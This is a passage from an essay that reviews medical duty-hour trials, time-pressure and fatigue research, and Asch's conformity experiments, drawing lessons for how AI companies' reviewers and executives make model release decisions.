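The trial did not show that shorter shifts reduced injuries to patients. Interns caused 20.9 preventable injuries per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 16.5 on the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the two units as a whole, the rates were almost identical. But the trial was too small to settle the question, because it had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% change in the rate of injuries caused by interns.

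### Two large trials of looser rules

After the 2011 limit took effect, program directors complained that training had suffered and that interns handed patients over more often, with no gain in safety. Two large trials then tested the effects of letting hospitals ignore some of the rules.

The first trial, FIRST, covered 117 surgical training programs in 2014 and 2015. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues randomly let some programs waive the limits on shift length and time off between shifts, while keeping the 80-hour weekly limit. Among nearly 139,000 patients, 9.1% in the flexible programs and 9.0% in the standard ones died or had a serious complication within 30 days. The council cited this result when it relaxed the rules in 2017.

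The second trial, iCOMPARE, randomly assigned 63 internal medicine programs to standard or flexible rules for the 2015–2016 academic year. Its main measure was the share of older patients who died within 30 days. It was a noninferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the flexible rules were worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case one percentage point. The death rate went from 12.6% the year before the trial to 12.5% during it in the flexible programs, and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard programs. It therefore fell by about 0.4 percentage points less under flexible rules. The researchers could be fairly confident that the true gap was below 0.93 points, so the flexible rules met the trial's standard for noninferiority.

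Passing this test is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because the result is compatible with both no harm and several extra deaths per thousand patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Patient safety outcomes under flexible and standard resident duty-hour rules* (2019), a summary from a US government health agency, reports no significant difference in deaths or in the agency's patient safety indicators. But the flexible rules did not pass the same kind of test for readmissions within 30 days or for long hospital stays, so the trial could not rule out that they worsened these outcomes by more than the margin.

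Hopkins and Secrest (2019), in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, objected that the margin would have allowed 2,646 extra deaths. That number is too high because it is 1% of all 264,585 admissions in the data, including those from the year before the trial and those to programs that kept the standard rules. The flexible rules could only have harmed patients in flexible programs during the trial year. If those patients made up about a quarter of the total, the margin would have allowed around 660 extra deaths, which is still a lot to count as "not worse."

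Their better objection is that the two groups barely differed. Flexible programs could use 28-hour shifts, but few did so often, and the two groups worked similar hours overall. NHLBI reports that when observers timed 80 interns at six of the programs, the average shift was 11.2 hours in both groups. Interns slept 6.85 hours a day in flexible programs and 7.03 in standard ones, according to HealthDay (2019), a gap of about 11 minutes. The trial is decent evidence about giving hospitals more freedom, but it provides little evidence about what happens when doctors lose a lot of sleep.

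### Shorter shifts, more errors

The next trial, ROSTERS, was meant to repeat the Boston study on a larger scale. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from six pediatric intensive care units across the United States. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. As in the Boston study, observers worked around the clock, this time for 72,102 hours, and doctors who didn't know the schedule rated the incidents.

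Residents made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79.0 on the long shifts, although the researchers had expected the shorter shifts to reduce errors. After adjusting for differences between the units and periods, the researchers put the increase at 53%.

Tiredness almost certainly wasn't the reason, because residents on the shorter shifts slept 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1 and did better on tests of alertness. They slept less than four hours on 9% of days, compared with 25% on the longer shifts.

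Results also varied widely between hospitals. Errors rose at three of the six units, almost sixfold at one of them, stayed about the same at two, and fell by roughly three-quarters at the other. With results this different, the average predicts little about another hospital and even less about an AI company.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | What researchers counted | Long or flexible shifts | Shorter shifts | Extra sleep on shorter shifts | Patients per doctor |
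|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2004 | Serious errors by interns, per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 | Nearly 1 hour a day | Kept steady with an extra intern |
| FIRST, 2016 | Deaths and serious complications within 30 days | 9.1% | 9.0% | No figure | Not recorded |
| iCOMPARE, 2019 | Deaths within 30 days | 12.5% | 12.2% | About 11 minutes a day | Left to each program |
| ROSTERS, 2020 | Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 | About 33 minutes a day | Rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |

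Workload is the most likely explanation for the conflicting results from Boston and ROSTERS. In Boston, four interns working about 60 hours a week replaced three working about 80, so total scheduled hours stayed roughly the same. The ROSTERS hospitals cut each resident's hours without adding enough residents to compensate, so each resident had about 31% more patients.

Errors rose at the three units where residents already had the most patients and fell at the one where they had the fewest, which fits this explanation. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts* reports that residents at one unit started with four or five patients each and those at another with ten. Charles Czeisler, who helped lead both trials, said that adding 25% to a load of ten patients takes a doctor to a breaking point.

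Errors that didn't involve residents also became more common, although only the residents had changed schedules. Subtracting the residents' errors from each unit's total leaves about 52 per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 84 on the short ones. Overloaded residents may have left more work for everyone else. Observers, who knew which schedule was running, may also have recorded more incidents on the new one.

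The statistics don't prove the workload explanation. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted the ROSTERS results for the number of patients per resident, treated as a continuous number, shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%. When they grouped workloads into four bands instead, the reduction shrank to 26%, and with three bands it became a 32% increase. The result isn't reliable because its direction depends on the number of bands, and the researchers called this part of their work exploratory.

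AI companies could most easily overlook medicine's lesson about workload. If five people who review safety tests each cut their week from 80 hours to 60, the team loses 100 hours of work a week. To do the same reviewing, the company needs to add one or two qualified reviewers or allow about a third more time before the launch. If it does neither, the reviewers will be better rested but will have to skim, which ROSTERS suggests could be worse than leaving them tired.

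Shorter shifts also don't always give people much more sleep. Doctors may use the time for something else, or a badly designed rota may have them trying to sleep at the wrong time of day. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a 2025 review, found that residents on shorter shifts were less sleepy and had fewer lapses of attention in some trials but not in others. In a trial in two Toronto intensive care units, Christopher Parshuram and colleagues compared 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules and found no significant difference in residents' overnight sleepiness or in harm to patients. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French advice on intensive care staffing published in 2025, also notes this result. A company that bans late meetings before a launch should therefore check whether its staff sleep more.

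### Handing patients over

When doctors work shorter shifts, they hand their patients to a colleague more often, and information gets lost. This happened even in the successful Boston trial. The researchers gave interns a template for handoffs and an hour of overlap in the evening, but some teams rarely used them properly. The night intern then often didn't know important parts of a patient's history, and sometimes described the patient poorly to senior doctors the next morning.

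Handoffs probably don't explain the ROSTERS result, because they increased at all six hospitals but errors rose at only three. Some hospitals might have managed handoffs better, but the researchers found no clear sign of this.

Better handoffs can prevent many errors, whatever hours doctors work. In a study published in 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a handoff method called I-PASS in nine residency programs. The doctor going off duty says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what still needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and what to do if it does. The doctor coming on duty then repeats the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*.

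The drop in errors in the I-PASS study was close to the 26% drop in serious errors in the Boston trial, though the two studies counted different kinds of error. The I-PASS study compared each hospital before and after the change, without a randomized control group, so other improvements during the same months could account for some of the drop.

Doctors can keep using the method for a long time. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handoffs and found that most were still better 18 months later. Readmissions and the other complications they tracked didn't change significantly. Most of this research involves trainees, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) notes that it is less clear whether experienced doctors would stick with the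 method.

Release decisions also involve handoffs. The people who run the tests pass their results to the people who write the reports, who pass those to an advisory group and a chief executive. Written reports should lose less information than a rushed conversation at 9 p.m. But the writer can't tell from a report whether the reader has understood it, which is what having the reader repeat the main points back is meant to show.

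### Errors that never become deaths

FIRST and iCOMPARE mainly counted deaths and complications, while the Boston trial and ROSTERS counted errors. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) warns against equating the two, because most errors never harm anyone.

When a doctor's mistake doesn't kill the patient, it is often because someone else caught it. In one case from the Boston trial, an intern calculated that a patient had a net gain of only 20 milliliters of fluid over 24 hours, and reported that the patient was stable. A nurse thought the patient seemed overloaded with fluid and asked for another look. A senior resident redid the sum and got 2,000 milliliters. The patient got the right drug and improved, so the mistake would not have shown up in a study of death rates.

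Hopkins and Secrest make the same argument about iCOMPARE. Senior residents, supervising doctors, pharmacists and nurses all check an intern's orders, so a well-run hospital should be able to keep death rates steady even if its interns are exhausted. A null result for deaths therefore doesn't show that tired interns think clearly, because other staff may have caught their mistakes.

Fewer people can catch an executive's mistake than an intern's. An intern's order goes through several people who can stop it within hours, and most of them have seen hundreds of similar orders. A chief executive's approval comes at the end of the process, when usually only the board can still reverse it, so a mistake may go unnoticed until customers find it.

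To learn whether tiredness is harming its decisions, an AI company would have to count smaller mistakes, such as test results that nobody read or figures that someone copied wrongly into a safety case. It makes only a handful of major releases a year and hopes never to see a catastrophe, so it could not detect an effect by counting catastrophes. Even iCOMPARE, with hundreds of thousands of admissions, could not rule out a modest effect on deaths.

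Researchers have also asked doctors about their own mistakes. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (2006) used monthly surveys of interns across the United States and linked long shifts to more errors. Later surveys, covered in Zona Medica's *Study finds that limiting resident-physician work hours improved patient safety outcomes*, found that patient safety improved after the 2011 limit. These studies are much larger than the Boston trial but provide weaker evidence. Interns who have just worked all night may be quicker to blame themselves. The later study compared 2002–2007 with 2014–2017, and hospitals also changed in many other ways between those periods.

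### Senior doctors after a night's work

The people who approve frontier models have usually spent years in their field, so they resemble senior surgeons more than interns. Senior surgeons are also used to responsibility, and no American duty-hour limit applies to them once they finish training.

The best-known study of doctors who had worked the night before a procedure found no sign that their patients did worse. Anand Govindarajan and colleagues (2015) used Ontario health records to study 38,978 patients who had one of 12 kinds of planned daytime procedure. Half had a doctor who had treated other patients between midnight and 7 a.m. The researchers matched each of these patients to one who had the same procedure from the same doctor on a day that didn't follow night work. Within 30 days, 22.2% of patients in the first group and 22.4% in the second had died, returned to the hospital or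 had a complication. The study was large enough to rule out all but a small increase in risk.

Eric Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022 after studying nearly 500,000 operations at 20 American hospitals. About 13,000 of the patients had a surgeon who had also operated the night before. Roughly 5.9% of them died or had a major complication, about the same as the rest.

These results are reassuring, but neither study measured how long the doctors had slept. A surgeon who saw one patient at 12:30 a.m. and was in bed by 2 a.m. counts as having worked at night. An earlier study at a single hospital, published by Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues in 2009, took account of how much time doctors had available for sleep. Overall, complications were about as common after night work as at other times. But among procedures that followed night work, the rate was 6.2% when the doctor had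 six hours or less available for sleep, and 3.4% when the doctor had more. The 3.4% figure is based on only 19 complications, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Surgeons can also postpone a planned operation or ask a colleague to do it. If those who feel worst do so, the records mostly cover surgeons who were fit to operate. Executives could likewise postpone a release decision or hand it over if the launch date can move and someone else has the authority to decide.

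Newer studies often compare operations done at night with operations done during the day, which doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue because the patients differ too. *Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors* (2021) found complications in 12% of gallbladder removals at night and 6.1% during the day, but the gap disappeared once the researchers compared similar patients. Junior surgeons also did most of the night operations. In *Night-time versus daytime surgical outcomes in chronic subdural hematomas* (2024), surgery for bleeding around the brain had good results in 94% of cases at night and 86% during the day.

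Having done the same operation hundreds of times might protect surgeons from the effects of fatigue. *Clinical Outcomes of Daytime Versus Nighttime Laparoscopic Appendectomy in Children* (2023) cites research in which sleep-deprived surgeons easily managed simpler tasks but had more trouble with mentally demanding ones. A frontier release is never quite routine, because each model can do things the last one couldn't.

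The biggest difference from a release decision is that the surgeon and patient have usually agreed to a planned operation days or weeks earlier, when the surgeon may have been well rested. The studies by Govindarajan and Sun therefore mostly test whether a tired expert can carry out a decision that has already been made. An executive who approves a model after a month of short nights is making the decision while tired, which those studies mostly do not test.

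## What time pressure does to a decision

The better-rested residents in the ROSTERS trial made more errors, probably because they had less time for each patient. Lack of time may do as much harm as lack of sleep. A deadline can leave people less time to gather evidence or less time to think about it. A safety adviser who receives 300 pages on Thursday evening before a Friday launch has too little time to think about them. If outside testers had the model for one week instead of four, there is also less evidence in those pages, and even a month of study would not reveal a fault that nobody had found.

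### Less time to think

Psychologists often describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. It models a choice between two options, such as whether dots on a screen are mostly moving left or right. The evidence is noisy and arrives over time, and the person keeps a running total that starts at zero, rises with evidence for the correct answer and falls with evidence for the wrong one. When the total reaches an upper or lower threshold, the person stops and gives the corresponding answer.

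The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves toward the correct answer. It is higher when the evidence is clear or the person processes it well. The thresholds lie at +a and −a, so a more cautious person has a larger a. If the noise has a strength of one, the formulas that Bogacz, Brown and colleagues give in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006) become:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av))

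mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh(av) rises from 0 toward 1 as av grows. When v and a are both 1, the person is wrong 12% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. A hurried person settles for less evidence, which lowers a. Halving a to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 units but raises the error rate to 27%.

One way to model tiredness is to halve v instead. The error rate is again 27%, but the average time rises to 0.92. The tired person makes as many errors as the hurried one but takes four times as long, and colleagues could easily mistake the slowness for care.

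| Person | Drift (v) | Threshold (a) | Errors | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, unhurried | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Rested, hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Tired, unhurried | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| Tired, hurried | 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 0.24 |
| Tired, extra cautious | 0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.05 |

The tired person has to double the threshold to get back to 12%, and then needs four times as long as the rested person. A sprint before a launch tires people and takes away the time they would need to compensate.

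Some evidence supports picturing tiredness this way. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, the drift on the more demanding task fell after a night without sleep and was still low after three hours of recovery sleep. By then the threshold on that task had also fallen, which could explain why the volunteers responded at their usual speed but made too many errors.

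Hurry does more damage when people start out leaning toward the wrong answer. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives a more general formula that lets the total start somewhere other than zero. Halving the threshold raises a rested person's errors from 21% to 54% if they start at −0.25, but only from 6% to 10% if they start at +0.25. A company whose last five models were safe will probably expect the sixth to be safe too. As long as that expectation is right, rushing will seem to do little harm.

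Similarly, in anchoring experiments, people who start from a suggested answer adjust away from it as they think, and they stop sooner when they are short of time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) argues that an AI system's recommendation can also act as an anchor. This could affect a hurried reviewer who starts from an AI-written summary of the test results.

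The model also suggests why a fixed date is a poor way to end a review. If everyone has to answer after exactly 0.76 units of time, the average for the rested, unhurried person, errors rise from 12% to 19%. The average time is the same, but errors rise because people can no longer finish clear cases early or take longer on close ones.

These percentages only illustrate the direction of the effects. Researchers typically apply the model to very fast choices between two options, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes. Even for these choices, the basic version doesn't match the response times of people or rats, according to *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*. Versions that let the drift vary from one trial to the next fit better. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects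 that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports effects of hurrying that a lower threshold alone can't produce.

The decision model leaves out the possibility that evidence can mislead, which is its most important omission for a release decision. Its drift always points toward the correct answer, so waiting helps. But if a test has a flaw that hides a dangerous ability, reading more of its results makes the reader more confident in the wrong conclusion. The decision model also has no option to restrict access or order another test.

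### Less time to look

Shortening the testing period makes testers more likely to miss a fault. If they would find a particular fault at a constant rate of r per day, the chance that they still haven't found it after T days is exp(−rT). At r = 0.1, they take ten days on average to find it. The chance that they miss it is 50% if they have 7 days, 25% if they have 14, and 5% if they have 30.

On the same numbers, if the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has such a fault, a week of testing that finds nothing should lower this only to 33%. A month of testing that finds nothing should lower it to 5%. So an executive who hears that testing found nothing also needs to know how long the testers had.

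Adding testers can partly make up for a short schedule. Twice as many people might double r, making one week of testing as effective as two, but only if they look in different places. Tired testers may find faults more slowly, and if r falls by half, a week of testing misses the fault 70% of the time.

Real faults also differ in how hard they are to find. At r = 0.01, testers miss a fault 93% of the time in a week and 74% of the time in 30 days, so an extra three weeks helps only a little. Testers tend to find the easy faults first, so a final week with no new faults may mean only that the remaining ones are hard to find. The case for a minimum test period therefore depends on what kind of fault the company is worried about.

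In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) asked 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, 16 clinical questions. Participants answered first from their own knowledge, then again after searching the medical literature for up to three, six or nine minutes per question.

Searching raised participants' share of correct answers from 36% to 65% when they felt they had plenty of time, but only from 31% to 41% when they felt they had too little. When they felt short of time, they also more often changed a right answer to a wrong one, so an incomplete search can apparently be worse than none on some questions.

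The size of this gap is uncertain. The researchers assigned the time limits at random but compared the answers by how much pressure people reported. Hard questions make people feel rushed and also lead to more wrong answers, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants were less confident in the answers they had rushed, whereas people short of sleep often don't notice that they are doing worse. A hurried adviser may therefore be able to say, if asked, that the evidence is too thin.

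### Experiments with hurried people

A well-known experiment on hurry concerns whether people notice a problem at all. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. They told some students they were already late, told others to go right over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

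Of the 8 students with time to spare, 5 (63%) offered some kind of help, compared with 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). The difference was statistically significant, but with groups this small the true effect could be much weaker.

Half of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps an injured stranger. Of those students, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. That gap could be chance, but a study of 40 people can't rule out a real effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the topic made no difference, though people often cite it that way.

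The interviews afterward may be more useful than the percentages. Almost all the hurried students remembered the man as possibly needing help, but many hadn't realized this as they walked past. Others did realize it and seemed anxious. Darley and Batson thought these students were torn between helping the man and helping the experimenter, who was relying on them to arrive on time. A reviewer rushing through transcripts could likewise see a strange exchange without recognizing it as a reason to stop, or recognize it and keep going because the product team is waiting for her.

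Researchers have tested judgment under pressure more directly in medicine. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) gave eight written cases to 42 senior residents at three Saudi hospitals. After each case, a computer told 23 of them that they were falling behind. These residents averaged 96 seconds per case, compared with 152 for the other 19. Their accuracy was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the others, so they made about 37% more errors.

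This experiment had no real time limit. The residents got the same messages however fast they worked, and nobody would have cut them off. The impression of being late was enough to make them hurry, so a launch date could harm a review even if the company would have been willing to move it.

An earlier experiment by the same team, described in Alqahtani's doctoral thesis, found no effect. The 18 residents who saw colored bars suggesting that they were behind schedule weren't significantly faster than the 19 who saw no bars. Accuracy was nearly identical with and without the bars, at 0.80 and 0.81 on simple cases and 0.25 and 0.26 on complex ones. Because the bars didn't significantly speed up the residents, the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of rushing.

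The harm in the later experiment may also have been limited to doctors with a middling level of experience and to cases that weren't too difficult. The researchers found this pattern in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, so it is only suggestive, but it makes sense. Someone who doesn't know enough to diagnose a case won't get it right with another minute of thought. In the drift-diffusion model, this person has a drift of zero and an error rate of 50% however long they take.

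A follow-up by the team, *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (2018), suggests how the errors arise. Doctors under pressure reported more stress and came up with about a quarter fewer plausible diagnoses. A rushed safety adviser might similarly judge each listed danger well but fail to think of one that isn't listed.

Other experiments have found no harm from speed. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues told some Canadian medical residents to be careful and thorough and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group took 30% longer per case but was no more accurate. Monteiro and colleagues then compared fast and slow conditions among 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors, and again found no significant difference in accuracy. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical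 Reasoning?* reports both kinds of result without settling the disagreement.

The severity of the pressure could explain part of the difference. The hurried Saudi residents spent 37% less time than their unhurried colleagues, while Norman and colleagues' fast group spent about 23% less than the careful group. The Saudi residents also kept hearing that they were late, which may have distracted them. Mild time pressure may do no harm until people start to skip steps. All these experiments used short written cases with the findings already supplied, so they tested only the effect of having less time to think.

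In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) found that 117 residents took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over incorrect ones. But the residents had no time limit, and people naturally spend longer on cases they find difficult. The study therefore shows that a fast diagnosis need not be careless, but not that it is safe to make someone go faster.

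Chess is useful for studying time pressure because a computer can judge both the quality of a move and the difficulty of the position. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analyzed more than 80,000 moves by professional players. Faster moves were better on average, even after adjusting for the complexity of the position and how close the best two moves were. Among moves that took equally long, however, players with more time left on the clock did slightly better. An extra 30 minutes was associated with a chance of finding the best move about 1.8 percentage points higher.

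Time pressure can make people take more risks or fewer. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, reviewed four decades of research and found that people took more risks under time pressure in 38.5% of the results and fewer in 61.5%. The researchers proposed that the direction depends on the kind of time limit, how bad the possible outcomes are and how prominent those outcomes are in people's minds. Executives who think mainly about a rival's launch may therefore react differently to a deadline from those who have just read about a possible attack on a hospital.

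Stress may worsen the effect of time pressure. In a University of Melbourne experiment, people judged whether a set of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* reports that when the target was achievable, stress and time pressure together cut the share of good decisions from 83% to 57%. Participants became too pessimistic, which in a release decision might mean rejecting a safe model. But the researchers hadn't planned to combine stress and time pressure, and were still trying to repeat the result.

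### The case for deadlines

Experienced people often recognize a situation almost at once, and more deliberation adds little. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, attributes this ability largely to knowledge gained through experience. A chess professional has seen thousands of positions and soon learns which moves lose. Someone who approves frontier models has made far fewer release decisions and may never find out which were mistakes. Quick recognition is probably more trustworthy in a security engineer who sees a familiar type of break-in than in an executive who has a good feeling about a new model.

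Long deliberation can also be a sign that more thinking won't help. If a committee has argued for two weeks over the same test results, the results probably don't contain a clear answer. A deadline might help by forcing the committee to either order a new test or decide under uncertainty.

Delay can also do harm. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its systems, and each week of waiting leaves those flaws open. When a company has to decide whether to withdraw a model that is already causing harm, a slow decision prolongs that harm. Bogacz and colleagues proved that, in the simple choices they studied, there is always a balance of speed and accuracy that earns the most reward, and caution beyond that point reduces the reward.

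To find that balance in the missed-fault example, suppose a model certainly has the fault, r = 0.1, and releasing it undetected would do as much damage as 100 days of delay. Suppose also that the company sets the length of testing in advance. The first day of testing prevents about 10% of the expected damage, equivalent to ten days of delay. By day 23, another day of testing prevents only about as much damage as a day of delay causes, so the company should stop there. If the damage were ten times as great, it should test for 46 days. It would be hard to justify a one-week test for the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers unless delay were also extremely damaging.

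*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a research review, describes a study in which people made better decisions when they found time pressure stimulating or enjoyable. But people may enjoy the pressure more when their work is already going well, so the study doesn't show that enjoying a short deadline protects the quality of their decisions.

The same review describes a study in which Leslie Perlow and colleagues observed one firm for 19 months. Quick decisions helped the firm grow at first, but a mounting and partly artificial sense of emergency then pushed managers to decide even faster. By the end, they were ignoring valid objections because deciding quickly had become more important to them than deciding correctly.

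## Conformity to a majority: Asch's experiments and their replications

A well-rested reviewer with enough time may still abandon a correct view because everyone else in the room disagrees. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch measured how often people do this, using a task so easy that people working alone almost never got it wrong.

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure in full. A group of male college students sat in a classroom for what they were told was a test of visual judgment. In each of 18 rounds, the experimenter put up two cards. One showed a single line, and the other showed three numbered lines, one of which was the same length as the single line. The students took turns, in seating order, calling out the number of the line they judged to match.

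All but one of the group members were working with Asch and had agreed on their answers in advance. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard almost everyone else before he spoke. The others answered correctly in six rounds, including the first two, which made them seem trustworthy. In each of the other 12, they all chose the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. They did not argue with the participant or act surprised at his answers.

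Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants who faced a unanimous group gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time in the 12 rounds in which the group answered wrongly. Of these participants, 94 (76%) yielded at least once, and 29 (24%) never did.

So 63% of the answers were correct, even though everyone who spoke before the participant had given a different answer. Popular accounts often leave this out. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on how psychologists portray human nature, criticizes the usual presentation of Asch's work for the same omission. Asch thought the independent answers needed explaining as much as the conforming ones did.

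Participants also varied widely around the average. Six followed the group all 12 times, while half of all participants made three errors or fewer. Most kept to the approach they had started with. If Asch's participants are divided into those who made at most two errors in the first six critical rounds and those who made more, 101 of the 123 stayed in the same category for the last six. Asch could not tell whether this reflected personality or a sense of commitment to whatever they did first. If it was commitment, a reviewer who goes along with a doubtful claim early in a meeting may find it harder to object later.

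### What weakens a majority

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported experiments in which he changed the number of opponents or gave the participant some support. The table combines their results with those from the main experiment.

| What the participant faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody else's answers | Under 1% |
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
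| Seven opponents | 37.1% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| A majority, plus one ally who answered correctly | About a quarter of the rate without an ally |
| A majority, plus one dissenter who was even more wrong | 9% |
| A unanimous majority, with the participant answering in writing | 12.5% |

Three opponents had about as much effect as fifteen, so even a small committee can put a lone objector under this kind of pressure.

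A single dissenter greatly reduced errors, even when the dissenter was also wrong. Errors fell to 9% when one person disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further from the correct length. A colleague who objects to a launch for a poor reason might therefore make it easier for someone else to object for a good one.

An ally who gives in can undo the benefit of having one. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 participants made no errors during that time. The ally then joined the majority, and participants began to yield about as often as people who had never had an ally. When the ally instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. Participants liked the ally but denied that he was the reason they had stayed independent, and all those who yielded underestimated how often they had.

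In the written version, 14 participants heard the group's answers but wrote down their own. They made about a third as many errors as people who had to answer aloud, and none chose the line furthest from the correct length. All but one assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so they still felt somewhat observed.

### Two reasons to go along

Asch interviewed his participants afterward. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others who yielded thought disagreeing revealed a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Some participants who never yielded had also come to believe the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw.

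Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) separated the wish to avoid disapproval (normative influence) from trust in other people's views as evidence (informational influence), two causes of conformity that were mixed together in these interviews. Researchers still use the distinction, for example in *Moral conformity in a digital world* (2024), which extends Asch's method to judgments of moral character and to groups of virtual agents.

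A safety adviser is under normative influence if she keeps quiet because she expects her colleagues to be annoyed. She still believes the model is dangerous and might say so in private. She is under informational influence if she changes her mind because three colleagues read the same logs and saw no problem. Asking her in private would not bring out her original view, because she no longer holds it.

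Informational influence can be reasonable even when the task is to compare lines. Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that someone with his eyes closed could safely trust a unanimous group. Asch's participants could see the lines, so they had to choose between their own eyesight and the group's answer, both of which are normally reliable.

To separate the two influences, Deutsch and Gerard ran versions of the experiment with 101 students at New York University. Each student faced a majority of three that gave wrong answers in 24 rounds. In half of these rounds, the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered. Students who sat with the others and answered aloud made an average of 7.1 errors, compared with 5.9 for students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. The partitions should have removed most of the normative influence, so the small drop suggests that much of the effect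 was informational. But some students did not realize that their answers were anonymous.

Asch's written version supports the opposite conclusion, since errors fell by about two-thirds when people did not have to speak. Neither experiment had more than 14 people in the conditions compared with the ordinary face-to-face version, so it is still unclear how much of the effect comes from fear of disapproval.

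Deutsch and Gerard found a much larger effect when students wrote down their own answer before they heard anyone else's. Face to face, this cut errors from 7.1 to 1.7, even though the students did not sign the paper and knew nobody would collect it. Behind partitions, students who wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each round made 3.9 errors, and those who wrote on paper made 1.4. A lasting record seems to have helped students stick to their judgment. This suggests that having committee members record their views before they hear anyone else's may matter more than keeping those views anonymous.

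### Replications since the 1950s

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996), the largest review of these experiments, combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, participants gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time, though the figure ranged from 0% to 60%. In experiments that copied Asch's method closely, the average was 25%, well below what Asch found.

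In the United States, where 97 of the experiments took place, conformity had declined since the 1950s. After allowing for other differences between the experiments, Bond and Smith put the decline at about 0.08 standard deviations per decade, compared with an average effect of 0.92. They thought growing individualism was one possible explanation. Some researchers have suggested that Asch's results were partly a product of the McCarthy era, when Americans had reason to fear standing out, but a steady decline over several decades does not show that.

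Conformity varied more between countries than it did with most changes to the procedure. It was higher in collectivist countries, where people tend to put a group's goals ahead of their own. Bond and Smith warned against treating this as weakness, because people in some cultures consider it tactful to agree in public while disagreeing in private. But a release committee would still miss information it needs if its members kept their disagreement private.

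Bond and Smith's review also qualifies two of Asch's findings. Larger majorities had more effect, but the data fitted a steady increase about as well as a curve that levels off, so it is less certain that the effect stops growing at three opponents, as it appeared to in Asch's experiments. Hiding a participant's answers from the majority made no significant difference to conformity, but only 14 of the experiments did this, and they differed from the rest in other ways, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help. The review left out experiments in which people wrote down their answers first, so it does not test Deutsch and Gerard's strongest result.

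Franzen and Mader (2023) ran a more recent replication at the University of Bern in 2021, reported in *The power of social influence*. They put each of 210 participants, mostly young adults, in a group with five people who were working for the researchers. These five gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Participants who received a flat fee followed them 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those who also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

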